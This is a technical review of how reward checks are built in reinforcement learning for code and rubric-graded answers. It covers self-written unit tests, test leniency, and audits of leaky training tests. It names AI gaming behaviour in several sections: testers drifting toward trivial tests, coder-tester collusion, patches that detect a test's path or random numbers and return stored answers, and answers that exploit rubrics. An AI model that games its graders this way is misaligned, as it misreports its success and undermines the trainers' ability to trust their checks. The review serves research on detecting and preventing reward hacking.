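Suppose the model first writes two tests for the shop, a strict one in which an order of exactly 50 ships free and an easy one in which an order of 80 ships free. It then writes ten programs. Four are correct and pass both tests. The other six wrongly charge for shipping on an order of exactly 50, so they pass only the easy test. If the tester's reward is the share of programs that pass, the strict test gets 0.4 and the easy test gets 1.0. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so strict tests get an advantage of −1, easy tests get +1, and training makes easy tests more likely.

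A test can be lenient even if it expects the right answer and the model wrote it before any code existed. Writing the tests first limits what the tester can know during one episode, meaning one round of writing, checking and scoring. The incentive to be lenient builds across episodes, because each update favors whatever kind of test scored well. *Black-box* test writing, in which the tester sees only the task description, has the same limitation because it prevents the tester from copying the solution but doesn't change which tests earn reward.

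Easy tests also weaken the coder's training if its reward depends on them. All ten programs pass the easy test, so the faulty programs receive the same reward as the correct ones.

Counting only correct programs doesn't help much. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a test for passing all correct code still encourages trivial tests. In the example, both tests pass all four correct programs, so they earn the same reward, but the model is more likely to get the easy one right.

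Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call this drift "permissiveness collapse". When they trained the tester in their system, CoVer, with a pass-based reward instead of their own, the model's average score on five programming benchmarks fell from 35.94% to 33.91%. Training with no tester gave 33.51%, so the tester trained on the pass-based reward contributed little. The paper describes that reward in two ways, as the share of all programs that pass and as full marks if every correct program passes, so it is unclear which version produced the loss. In either case, the coder's reward came from existing tests, so lenient new tests could not inflate it.

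The loss was larger in a system whose own tests do influence the coder's reward. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the part of the tester's reward that favors strict tests. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model's average programming score after training was 35.3% instead of 42.2%, barely above the 34.7% it had before training. These scores measure programs, so they are indirect evidence about the tests. Wang and colleagues examined the tests themselves and report that a tester rewarded only for valid tests drifted towards trivial ones.

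### How training can preserve a misreading

An incorrect test can also survive training, even when it is strict. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju studied a mistake much like the one in the shop in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*", then had it make up its own exercises. For each exercise, the model wrote a one-sentence specification and a program, and the program's output served as the expected answer. The model then answered the exercise eight times from the specification alone and trained on the answers that matched.

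The expected answer contained the misreading in every exercise the researchers checked, even though it existed before any attempt at a solution. After three rounds, the model answered held-out questions correctly at most 3% of the time. When the expected answers came from a separate program written by the original model, which did not have the planted misreading, the model answered correctly between 23% and 58% of the time in four runs.

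Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the failure with the model's own answers follows almost automatically from the design, because they had also trained the model to write programs with the mistake. The success depended on a second author known not to make that mistake, and developers usually don't know which mistakes to look for.

Correct expected answers were not always enough either. The procedure trained only on exercises where between one and seven of the model's eight answers matched the expected one. If all eight shared a misreading, none matched, and the model learned nothing from that exercise. For this reason, a second planted misreading, which affected nearly every answer, barely changed in most runs.

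The corrected models also began to overcorrect. When the limit was missing from a list, they increasingly counted the next value above it. In the shop, this would be like learning that an order of 50 ships free and then shipping an order of 49 free too. A check that tries only an order of 50 would miss this error. The models may have overcorrected because almost every exercise about limits had included the limit in the list, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

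### Rewarding strict tests without a known solution

ZeroCoder tries to make strict tests pay without any human-written answers. The model writes eight programs and eight tests for each task, and the system runs every program on every test. A selection rule uses the pattern of passes to pick out programs that are probably correct, and the system chooses one of these at random. It then makes mutants (broken copies) of the chosen program. If a test can run, its reward is:

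reward = agreement + λ × share of mutants rejected

Agreement is 1 if the chosen program passes the test and 0 otherwise. A test that can't run loses a point. The weight on strictness, λ, rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, so strictness counts for more once the tester has learned to write usable tests. A test that accepts everything scores 1, while a test that accepts the chosen program and rejects half of its mutants scores between 1.5 and 1.75, depending on λ.

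This reward works only if the chosen program is right. If the selection rule picks one of the six faulty shop programs, the correct test for an order of 50 gets no credit for agreement, while a test whose expected result is a charge gets full credit. In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying circular problem, which is that confirming a test is good requires reliable code, whose reliability can only be confirmed with good tests.

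The published formula also seems to reward impossible tests. A test that no program can pass rejects every mutant, so it would earn a reward of 1.5 late in training, more than a correct test that rejects fewer than a third of the mutants. The software could prevent this by counting mutants only when the chosen program passes the test.

The method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average programming score from 34.7% to as much as 39.8% without using any known answers. Fan and colleagues found that the selection rules could become less accurate as the model changed. When they used ten problems with known answers to readjust the rule before each training step, the score reached 42.2%.

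Another experiment fixed the model's own tests in advance. The untrained model wrote one set of tests per problem, and training then rewarded only the coder for passing them. The score fell to 31.1%. Generating new tests during training, without rewarding the tester, gave 32.9%. Fixed tests can't become more lenient, but if they are weak from the start, the coder can learn to pass them with faulty programs.

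### Rewarding tests for the information they give

CoVer compares each new test with tests already known to be correct. Every program gets a score, *y*, for the share of the known tests it passes. The tester then earns a reward according to how much a program's result on the new test, *e*, reveals about that score. The measure is mutual information:

information = Σ P(*e*, *y*) × ln [P(*e*, *y*) / (P(*e*) × P(*y*))]

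The sum covers every combination of result and score, and P is the share of programs with that combination. Suppose the known tests give the four correct shop programs one score and the six faulty programs a lower one. The new test for an order of 50 separates the two groups perfectly:

0.4 × ln [0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4)] + 0.6 × ln [0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6)] ≈ 0.67

The test for an order of 80 gets zero reward because every program gets the same result, so it can't distinguish better programs from worse ones. A test that wrongly expects a charge on an order of 50 also separates the two groups perfectly, but the better programs fail it and the worse ones pass. To exclude such tests, CoVer gives a test no reward unless better programs tend to pass it.

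Partial scores matter early in training, when few programs pass all the known tests. If *y* recorded only complete success, nearly every program would have the same value and almost no test could earn a reward. In the experiment, recording only complete success lowered the average from 35.94% to 34.75%. This 1.19-point drop is about twice the 0.61-point difference between two complete runs of the unchanged system, so the evidence for partial scores is suggestive but not strong.

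The known tests also limit what the tester can learn. If those tests covered only orders of 20 and 80, all ten shop programs would have the same score, and a new test for an order of 50 would earn no reward for exposing a real fault. The tester therefore learns to find only differences that the known tests already detect.

The trained tester also misses some faults that the known tests catch. In one example from Nunez and Najafirad, a program should have copied one list into another but instead made both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. The program passed all 16 of the tester's selected tests but failed four of the eight known ones. A test had to copy, then change, then query to expose the fault, and none of the new tests combined those steps.

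### Learning to be right before learning to be strict

A known solution is more flexible than a set of known tests because running it gives an expected answer for any valid input. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a known solution to train the tester in two stages. The tester sees the task and one of the coder's programs, then writes an input and an expected answer.

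In stage 1, a test earns 1 if the known solution gives the expected answer and the test isn't copied from an example in the task description. Otherwise, it earns 0. In stage 2, the tester sees only faulty programs, and to earn 1 its test must also make the program it was shown fail. Suppose orders of 50 and 80 should both ship free, but a faulty shop program charges shipping on the order of 50. A test that expects free shipping on either order earns 1 in stage 1, but only the test with the order of 50 earns 1 in stage 2.

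Starting with stage 2 worked badly because an untrained tester almost never satisfied both conditions, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers switched to stage 2 once about 75% of the tests were correct.

Stricter tests helped mainly when the model used them to choose among several programs. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem in the TACO benchmark, and the system chose one using both the model's tests and a public test. After both stages of training, the chosen program was correct 39.4% of the time, compared with 36.7% after the same amount of training with only the stage 1 reward. Without selection, the two models' programs were correct about equally often (24.1% and 24.2%).

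### Proposing a formal specification before solving it

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, come closest to committing first. Their system makes up new programming problems, each a formal specification, and repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts each existing specification ten times, writing a program and a proof.
2. A verifier called Verus accepts an attempt only if it proves that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.
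3. The solver trains on accepted solutions, with at most one for each specification.
4. A proposer reads examples labeled by how often the solver succeeded, then writes new specifications at a requested difficulty.

The proposer earns no reward when the solver succeeds, so training does not push it towards easier specifications. The system requests equal numbers of easy, medium, hard and so far unsolved problems. This controls difficulty only loosely. The solver's average success rate was 55% on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

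A weak specification also does less harm here than a weak test. In the shop, a faulty program that passes a weak test is labeled a correct solution to the owner's problem. A specification the system invented has no owner, so a weak one only defines an easier exercise, which an accepted program does solve. Wilf and colleagues illustrate their method with a sorting function that must return a sorted list. That condition alone would also accept a function that always returned an empty list. The system discards invalid specifications but does not check whether the valid ones define useful tasks.

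With verification, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 65.6% of the problems in one benchmark on the first try, compared with 31.8% when the system trained on every attempt, right or wrong. But if someone formalized the shop's rule wrongly, as "free above 50", training would still reinforce the faulty program.

### A tester that gains when the coder fails

Code-A1 uses two separate models with opposed rewards, a coder and a tester. The coder writes a program, and the tester reads it and writes five tests meant to break it. The system runs a known solution on each test's input. If the tester predicted the wrong answer, the system substitutes the right one and keeps the test, but the tester loses credit for validity. The system discards duplicate tests and inputs that cause an error.

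The coder's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. For a problem's first set of tests, the tester's reward is:

reward = α × share of valid tests + (1 − α) × (1 − share of tests the program passes)

The researchers set α to 0.5. If all the tests are valid and the program passes 40% of a strict set, the tester earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the program passes every test in an easy set, the tester earns only 0.5, so it now gets a higher reward for writing the strict set.

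The effect of the different rewards is easiest to see on single tests for the shop. The last two columns assume that the tester has seen one of the faulty programs:

| Test | Share of programs that pass | CoVer | Two-stage training, stage 2 | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 50, expects free shipping | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Order of 80, expects free shipping | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Order of 50, expects a charge | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

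The easy test does better only on the pass rate. Code-A1 gives the wrong test some credit because its input exposes the fault once the system has corrected the answer. Without that correction, a tester trained to defeat the solver could succeed by writing tests with wrong answers. For example, a test that required a shipping charge on an order of 80 would fail every correct program. To make the correction, Code-A1 needs a known solution for every training problem, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

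The system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. When it has stored tests for a problem, the coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on old and new tests, and the tester gets a higher reward if the new tests are harder than the old ones. The system removes a test only after programs have passed it as often as they failed it. This stops the coder from losing earlier fixes and reduces the tester's reward for writing easier tests.

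Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with training on existing tests and with black-box self-play, in which one model writes both programs and tests but can't see the programs when it writes the tests. The scores are averages over three programming benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Existing tests | Black-box self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
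| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 came first at every model size, but its lead over training on existing tests was at most about one point and shrank to 0.35 points for the largest model. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences this small could be chance. It calls the existing tests human-annotated, although the training problems come from KodCode, a dataset whose title describes it as synthetic. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about tests that people wrote carefully.

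Seeing the code made a larger difference. When the researchers hid the program from Code-A1's tester, the smallest model's average fell from 56.95 to 55.00. One example illustrates how reading a program can help a tester. A program meant to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target passed all the existing tests but could return the same set twice. After training, the tester exposed the fault by trying a list containing −2 and four 1s.

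### Do the coder and tester collude?

Wang and colleagues argue that the coder and tester must be separate models, because a single model that could see its own code would collude with itself by writing trivial tests. The reward values make this plausible. If one model collected both rewards, it would earn 0.4 as coder and 0.8 as tester with the strict set, for a total of 1.2. With the easy set, it would earn 1.0 and 0.5, for a total of 1.5. It would therefore earn a higher total reward by writing easy tests, even though the tester's own reward favors strict ones.

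But GRPO does not normally add the two rewards. It compares each set of tests with other sets written for the same prompt, so the strict set still gets the higher advantage, 0.8 against 0.5. Sharing weights might lead to collusion less directly, but it would take an experiment to find out.

The paper doesn't contain one. It supports the claim by citing a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues of models that tamper with their own rewards. Its only single-model comparison is black-box, so the condition in which collusion should appear is missing from the results for the smallest model:

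| | Tester can't see the code | Tester sees the code |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 55.88 | Not tested |
| Two separate models | 55.00 | 56.95 |

When the code was hidden from the tester, separate models did slightly worse than a shared one. The results therefore give some support for letting the tester see the code, but they don't support the claim that using separate models is what makes this safe.

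The two-stage system is a partial counterexample because it improved at both tasks even though it uses one shared model whose tester sees the code. On TACO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 12.3% of problems in one attempt after joint training, compared with 11.2% after training only as a coder. When each model used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, these figures rose to 20.5% and 11.9%. But the coder's reward came only from the dataset's tests, so a lenient tester could not have increased it. Collusion would require the coder to be rewarded for passing tests its own model writes, and none of these systems combines that with a shared model whose tester can see the code.

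### When the tester should see the code

Seeing the code weakened the tests in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, but it seems to have helped in Code-A1. The most likely reason is that the models in the earlier experiment had to supply the expected answers themselves, whereas in Code-A1 the known solution replaces any answer the tester copies from the code. The tester can therefore use the code to choose a revealing input without also deciding the correct output.

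This resembles the division suggested earlier for human teams, between choosing inputs and supplying answers. Wang and colleagues also tried a complete division, with a tester that wrote only inputs. The coder averaged 56.59, nearly matching the full system's 56.95. However, the tester became much worse at writing complete tests, which matters if it will later work on problems without a known solution.

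Such problems are normal after training. When Wang and colleagues used their trained tester to choose among finished programs, they hid the programs from it. Xu and colleagues let their tester see the programs, and their 7-billion-parameter model's own tests raised its success rate on TACO from 24.1% to 35.4%. Before training, the same procedure had raised it only from 14.4% to 18.7%. Stage 1 had rewarded the tester for predicting the right answer while seeing a possibly faulty program, so it may have learned not to copy the program's answer. Xu and colleagues didn't compare these tests with tests written without seeing the code, so hiding the programs might have worked even better.

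If something other than the shop's new program, such as a trusted old checkout, can supply the correct charge, a tester can read the new code, notice the comparison with 50, and choose 50 as an input. Otherwise, it is safer not to show the tester the code.

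## Training against checks fixed in advance

In most reinforcement learning on code, the trainers choose the tests before the model's first attempt, and those tests decide its reward. These training runs therefore show what fixing the check in advance achieves when someone else writes it. The model can't copy its own mistakes into the expected answers. But a weak or wrong test usually stays in place for the whole run, and the model earns undeserved reward each time it repeats a mistake the test accepts.

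For example, the pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* takes a finished change from a public project, separates the developers' fix from their tests, and confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The tests exist before the model's attempt, but the developers may have written them after their own fix. The Qwen Team found that some tests even required typographical errors in the output. Choosing the tests before the model's attempt can't prevent this, because such a test already fits an earlier solution.

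### How a false pass becomes a habit

A test gives a *false pass* when it accepts a wrong solution and a *false failure* when it rejects a correct one. Suppose the trainers test the shop's program only on orders of 20 and 80. The model writes eight programs, of which two are correct, three wrongly charge for shipping on an order of exactly 50, and three fail the tests. Under GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, all five passing programs get the same advantage of about +0.77, including the three with the shipping error, and the three that fail get about −1.29.

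Even a rare shortcut can matter when training involves many attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes training on 1,568 tasks at a time with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per step. If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a gap in the tests, two or three will do so in each step, and rewarding them makes later attempts more likely to do the same.

False passes also differ from random grading errors. If a grader reverses a random 10% of its verdicts, the errors favor no particular program and tend to average out, whereas a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments on both kinds of error. Models tolerated up to 15% random errors with little loss, but when systematic false passes were added to arithmetic training, the effects ranged from a lower plateau in performance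 to collapse. Researchers had planted those systematic errors, so it remained unclear how much harm the gaps in real tests would do.

### A preregistered comparison of weak and strict tests

Zhang tested this on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. To find the leaky problems, Zhang had an untrained model write 16 solutions for each problem and ran both sets of tests on them. A problem's leakiness was the share of solutions that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. Of the 250 training problems, 77 were leaky by this measure.

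Zhang then trained two copies of the model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 250 problems. Zhang rewarded one copy for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times with different random seeds. After 400 training steps, Zhang tested both copies on 292 new problems and graded their answers with the extra tests.

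The copy trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the copy trained on the weak tests, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 higher. Zhang had registered 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss from the weak tests, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, within that limit. The grading, if anything, favored the strict copy, because it used the same kind of test that copy had trained on. But training raised both copies' scores by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the benefit.

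The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, with no matching gain on new problems. On the leaky problems, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these apparent false passes and judged 48% of the programs to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit.

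Most of these mistakes seem to predate training. Untrained models already made the same characteristic errors, and the share of false passes didn't grow during training. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a rise of four points. In these experiments, training against weak tests seems to have left existing errors uncorrected rather than introduced new ones. Small models working on short problems have little opportunity to discover elaborate shortcuts, so larger models on longer tasks may behave differently.

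Zhang repeated the whole comparison with the two other models:

| | Qwen, 1.5 billion | DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness before training and false passes during it | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Share of false passes that were really wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Lead of the strict copy on leaky new problems, in points | +1.6 | −1.4 | Positive but inconclusive |

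The main result hardly depends on the method of analysis. Six ways of calculating the upper bound for the Qwen model gave values between 0.70 and 1.07 points, all below the registered margin. The last row of the table is much less reliable. Zhang decided to analyze the leaky new problems separately only after seeing the data, and five of the 47 problems account for 60% of the Qwen gap. Without those five, the interval includes zero. Zhang also ran 106 reasonable versions of this analysis and adjusted for the choice among them, which gave p-values from 0.09 to 0.39. The DeepSeek result is in the opposite direction, so the study doesn't establish that weak tests harm performance on leaky problems in particular.

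The study's own checks needed revision too. The first plan required a trial audit of 24 false passes before the main runs, but eight of the verdicts depended on faults in the tests. A replacement trial also failed. Zhang then switched to auditing every false pass and published the failed plans with the new one. No training results existed at either point, so Zhang could not have fitted the change to them.

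### How often training tests are wrong

Zhang's experiment answered a question raised by a June 2026 audit, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026). Rajan asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first version reported success on 14 tasks (28.6%). The November version lowers this to 11 (22.4%), because the supposedly wrong patches for the other three were really the developers' fix.

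The rate depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the 22.4%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks. Both had seen part of the correct fix, which a model in training normally wouldn't see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%. A patch counted if it differed from the developers' fix on any input that Rajan's checks tried, and some of those differences may be legitimate. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the rates with part of the fix in view fell to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

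These figures show how many tests a determined attacker can fool, which is different from how often ordinary training rewards a wrong solution. To estimate the latter, Rajan examined agents' past solutions in three public training sets, where each solution had earned its place or its reward by passing tests:

| Training data | Passing patches checked | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
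| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

One wrong patch in SWE-smith detected the exact path that the test checked, and another detected the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. LLMs made all the final judgments, and a second model's review would have raised the SWE-smith rate to as much as 10.5%. The SWE-smith sample also excluded patches identical to the correct fix, so the rate for the whole set is probably a little lower.

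False failures may be more common on hard tasks. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because a broken test can make a task look hard. In *The Verification Horizon*, tasks that a model never solved were also much more likely to be of poor quality. If every attempt fails, the computing time is wasted, and if only a wrong solution passes, training also pushes the model away from correct ones.

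### Catching hacks that the tests reward

A sound test can still reward cheating, for example when an agent finds the published fix online and copies it. In *The Verification Horizon*, attempts that retrieved such a fix passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalizes suspicious steps. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks for new ways to cheat, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

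The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected hack | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected hack | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

If we looked only at the total, the monitor would seem to have made the model worse. The improvement in the first row is large, but the same monitor supplied both the training penalty and the measurement. If the model learned tricks the monitor didn't recognize, the measurement would count them as honest successes.

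Xiaomi's team did more of its checking before training. For *MiMo-V2.6*, a coding agent attempted each coding task four times, and an auditing agent compared its judgment of each solution with the test result. Disagreements exposed tests that were too weak or too strict. The team also reran tests eight times to find unstable ones, removed traces of the correct fix from the working environment, and blocked access to published solutions.

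A separate "hack agent" then searched for ways to cheat. After each round of repairs, the agent searched again and often found more weaknesses, and the team continued until it found none. During training, a grading agent compared attempts on most of the coding tasks and set the reward to zero for any it confirmed as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run, but this figure excludes any hacks the graders missed. The report doesn't separate the effects of the different measures.

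Here the developers changed their tests after seeing solutions, which could have made the tests self-confirming. But they compared each solution with the task description and didn't treat a passing program as proof of the right answer. They also made most of these changes before training, so the model couldn't gradually shift the tests towards its own output.

### Rubrics written before the answers

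Many tasks have no test that a computer can run. For these, trainers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. A judging model decides which criteria an answer meets. If the shop trained a model to answer customers, a rubric might give five points for stating the shipping rule correctly and two for explaining how to track an order. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing rubrics on expert guidance, covering several aspects of quality, and penalizing common errors.

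A model can still earn undeserved points in two ways when the rubric is fixed in advance, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with a fixed rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and used a panel of three stronger models to check those verdicts.

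With the weaker judge, the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Both judges used the same rubrics, so the weaker judge's growing error came from how it applied them.

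A stronger judge couldn't make up for criteria missing from the rubrics. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Based on a correlation, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so longer answers scored well even when the extra claims were wrong.

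A rubric can also reward a wrong answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write rubrics for 150 questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence could not answer the question scored 36.

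The models that wrote the rubrics saw only the question and the evidence, so no answer could have influenced them. Even so, an attacking model that read the rubrics could exploit 8% to 26% of them, depending on which model wrote them. An exploit was a dishonest answer that scored at least as high as the honest one. On 45 especially difficult questions, the attacker exploited at least 36% of the models' rubrics but none of the rubrics based faithfully on the researchers' own list of permitted and forbidden claims.

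The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model decides whether an answer was dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed that model but kept the same 45 attacks and scores, the exploitation rate ranged from 33% to 76%. The experiment also involved no training and didn't compare these rubrics with revised ones.

### Rubrics revised after seeing the answers

The most direct evidence for revising rubrics as the answers change comes from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). During training, an LLM compared pairs of answers and used the differences to write new criteria. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than one trained on fixed rubrics written by people. The evaluation used rubrics that never changed and contained none of the new criteria, so revising the criteria during training couldn't make the test easier.

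*DRACO* (2026) gives one reason revision might help. Agents trained on fixed rubrics earned about 95% of the available reward within 25 steps, which left little difference between good and bad attempts to learn from. With rubrics written for each group of attempts, average rewards were 67% and 74% in two versions of the method. The lower scores don't show that the revised rubrics were better, because the method is designed to find criteria that at least one attempt will fail. When the researchers rescored these attempts with the fixed rubrics, which these agents had never trained on, the attempts earned 91%, so the agents had still met most of the old standards.

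Revising the rubric during training can also target cheating. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training a model to write research reports, using rubrics that change as the model finds new evidence. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the method also adds rules against new forms of reward hacking as they appear.

A rubric written in response to an answer may not be an independent check on it. *CriticGen* (2026) compared rubrics written for different answers to the same 180 questions and found that the criteria changed with the answer. The paper treats this as a strength because an evaluator can respond to the particular faults in each answer, but it can also mean that two answers to the same question have to meet different standards. For example, if a reply to a customer is very polite but omits the shipping rule, a judge who reads the reply first might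 write a rubric about tone and never ask whether the customer learned the rule.

*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to get some of the benefit of revising a rubric without changing it during training. It looks for bad answers that the rubric fails to penalize, repairs the rubric, and then keeps it fixed. Xiaomi's team used a similar approach for some of its coding tasks. An agent studied several earlier attempts and wrote criteria for the code and for the way it was produced, and these criteria were reused throughout training. The final reward was the test result multiplied by the two rubric scores, so a program that failed its tests got no reward, even if its rubric scores were high.

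### Stale checks and moving checks

A fixed check keeps scores comparable, and nobody can loosen it to suit the model. But it becomes less useful if the model learns to exploit its gaps or if nearly every attempt passes. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve. Its experiments support monitoring, but they compare a regularly updated monitor with no monitor. To show that the updates matter, the team would also need to train a model with the first version of the monitor unchanged. Zhang's results suggest that at least some weak tests do little additional damage over a short training run.

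Revising tests can also introduce errors. When Rajan had an LLM write new tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. In one version of the procedure, an LLM judge rated seven of eight flawed tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. With better checking, Rajan later produced tests that accepted the correct fix and rejected the wrong patch for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

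Trainers can reasonably compromise by keeping the check fixed within a training round and revising it between rounds. As with the shop owner's amendments, the reason for each change should come from the task. If the trainers notice programs that charge for shipping on an order of 50, they can return to the shop's rule and add the missing test. If the model keeps failing that test, they should reread the rule before removing the test. They can also keep a separate evaluation that never changes, so that they don't mistake the effect of an easier check for an improvement in the model. No experiment described here compares revision schedules, so it is unclear how often trainers should revise the check.

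### Training a model to commit first

In all these systems, someone other than the model being trained supplies the check. The models in the previous section write their own training tests, but those experiments didn't isolate the effect of committing to the tests in advance. A limited literature search found no experiment that trains a model to commit to its checks before solving a task and then measures how often those checks accept its own wrong solutions.

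The closest experiment trained models to check their work afterwards. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents working on command-line tasks. The agents checked their first complete solution more than 99% of the time but noticed only 61% of the wrong solutions. When an agent found no error, its solution was correct only 52% of the time.

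To improve this, Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over after a small model produced a solution, to check and repair it. They then trained the small model to imitate the stronger one's continuation. The share of tasks solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points across three models. This showed that training can make late checking more useful, but they didn't compare late checking with checks written in advance.

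Two other systems write the check first but don't settle whether training a model to do so helps. The agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) writes tests from a bug report, keeps those that fail on the old code, and uses them to guide its repairs. Held-out tests then evaluate the final patch once. This order suits a training experiment, but the experiment would still need to compare a model trained to work this way with one trained to write its tests last. *Veritas* (2026) generates programs that evaluate agents' attempts before those attempts exist. With the same model, the agreement score for such programs ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 depending on the software around the model, so an experiment on fixing checks in advance would have to keep that software the same.

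In a direct experiment, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same tasks. The first would write its tests before its program and be unable to change them, the second would write them first but could edit them, and the third would write them last. The researchers would reward each copy's programs using tests the model didn't write, so a copy couldn't raise its reward by writing easy tests. On new tasks, they would count how often each copy's tests accepted its own wrong programs and how often they rejected correct ones.
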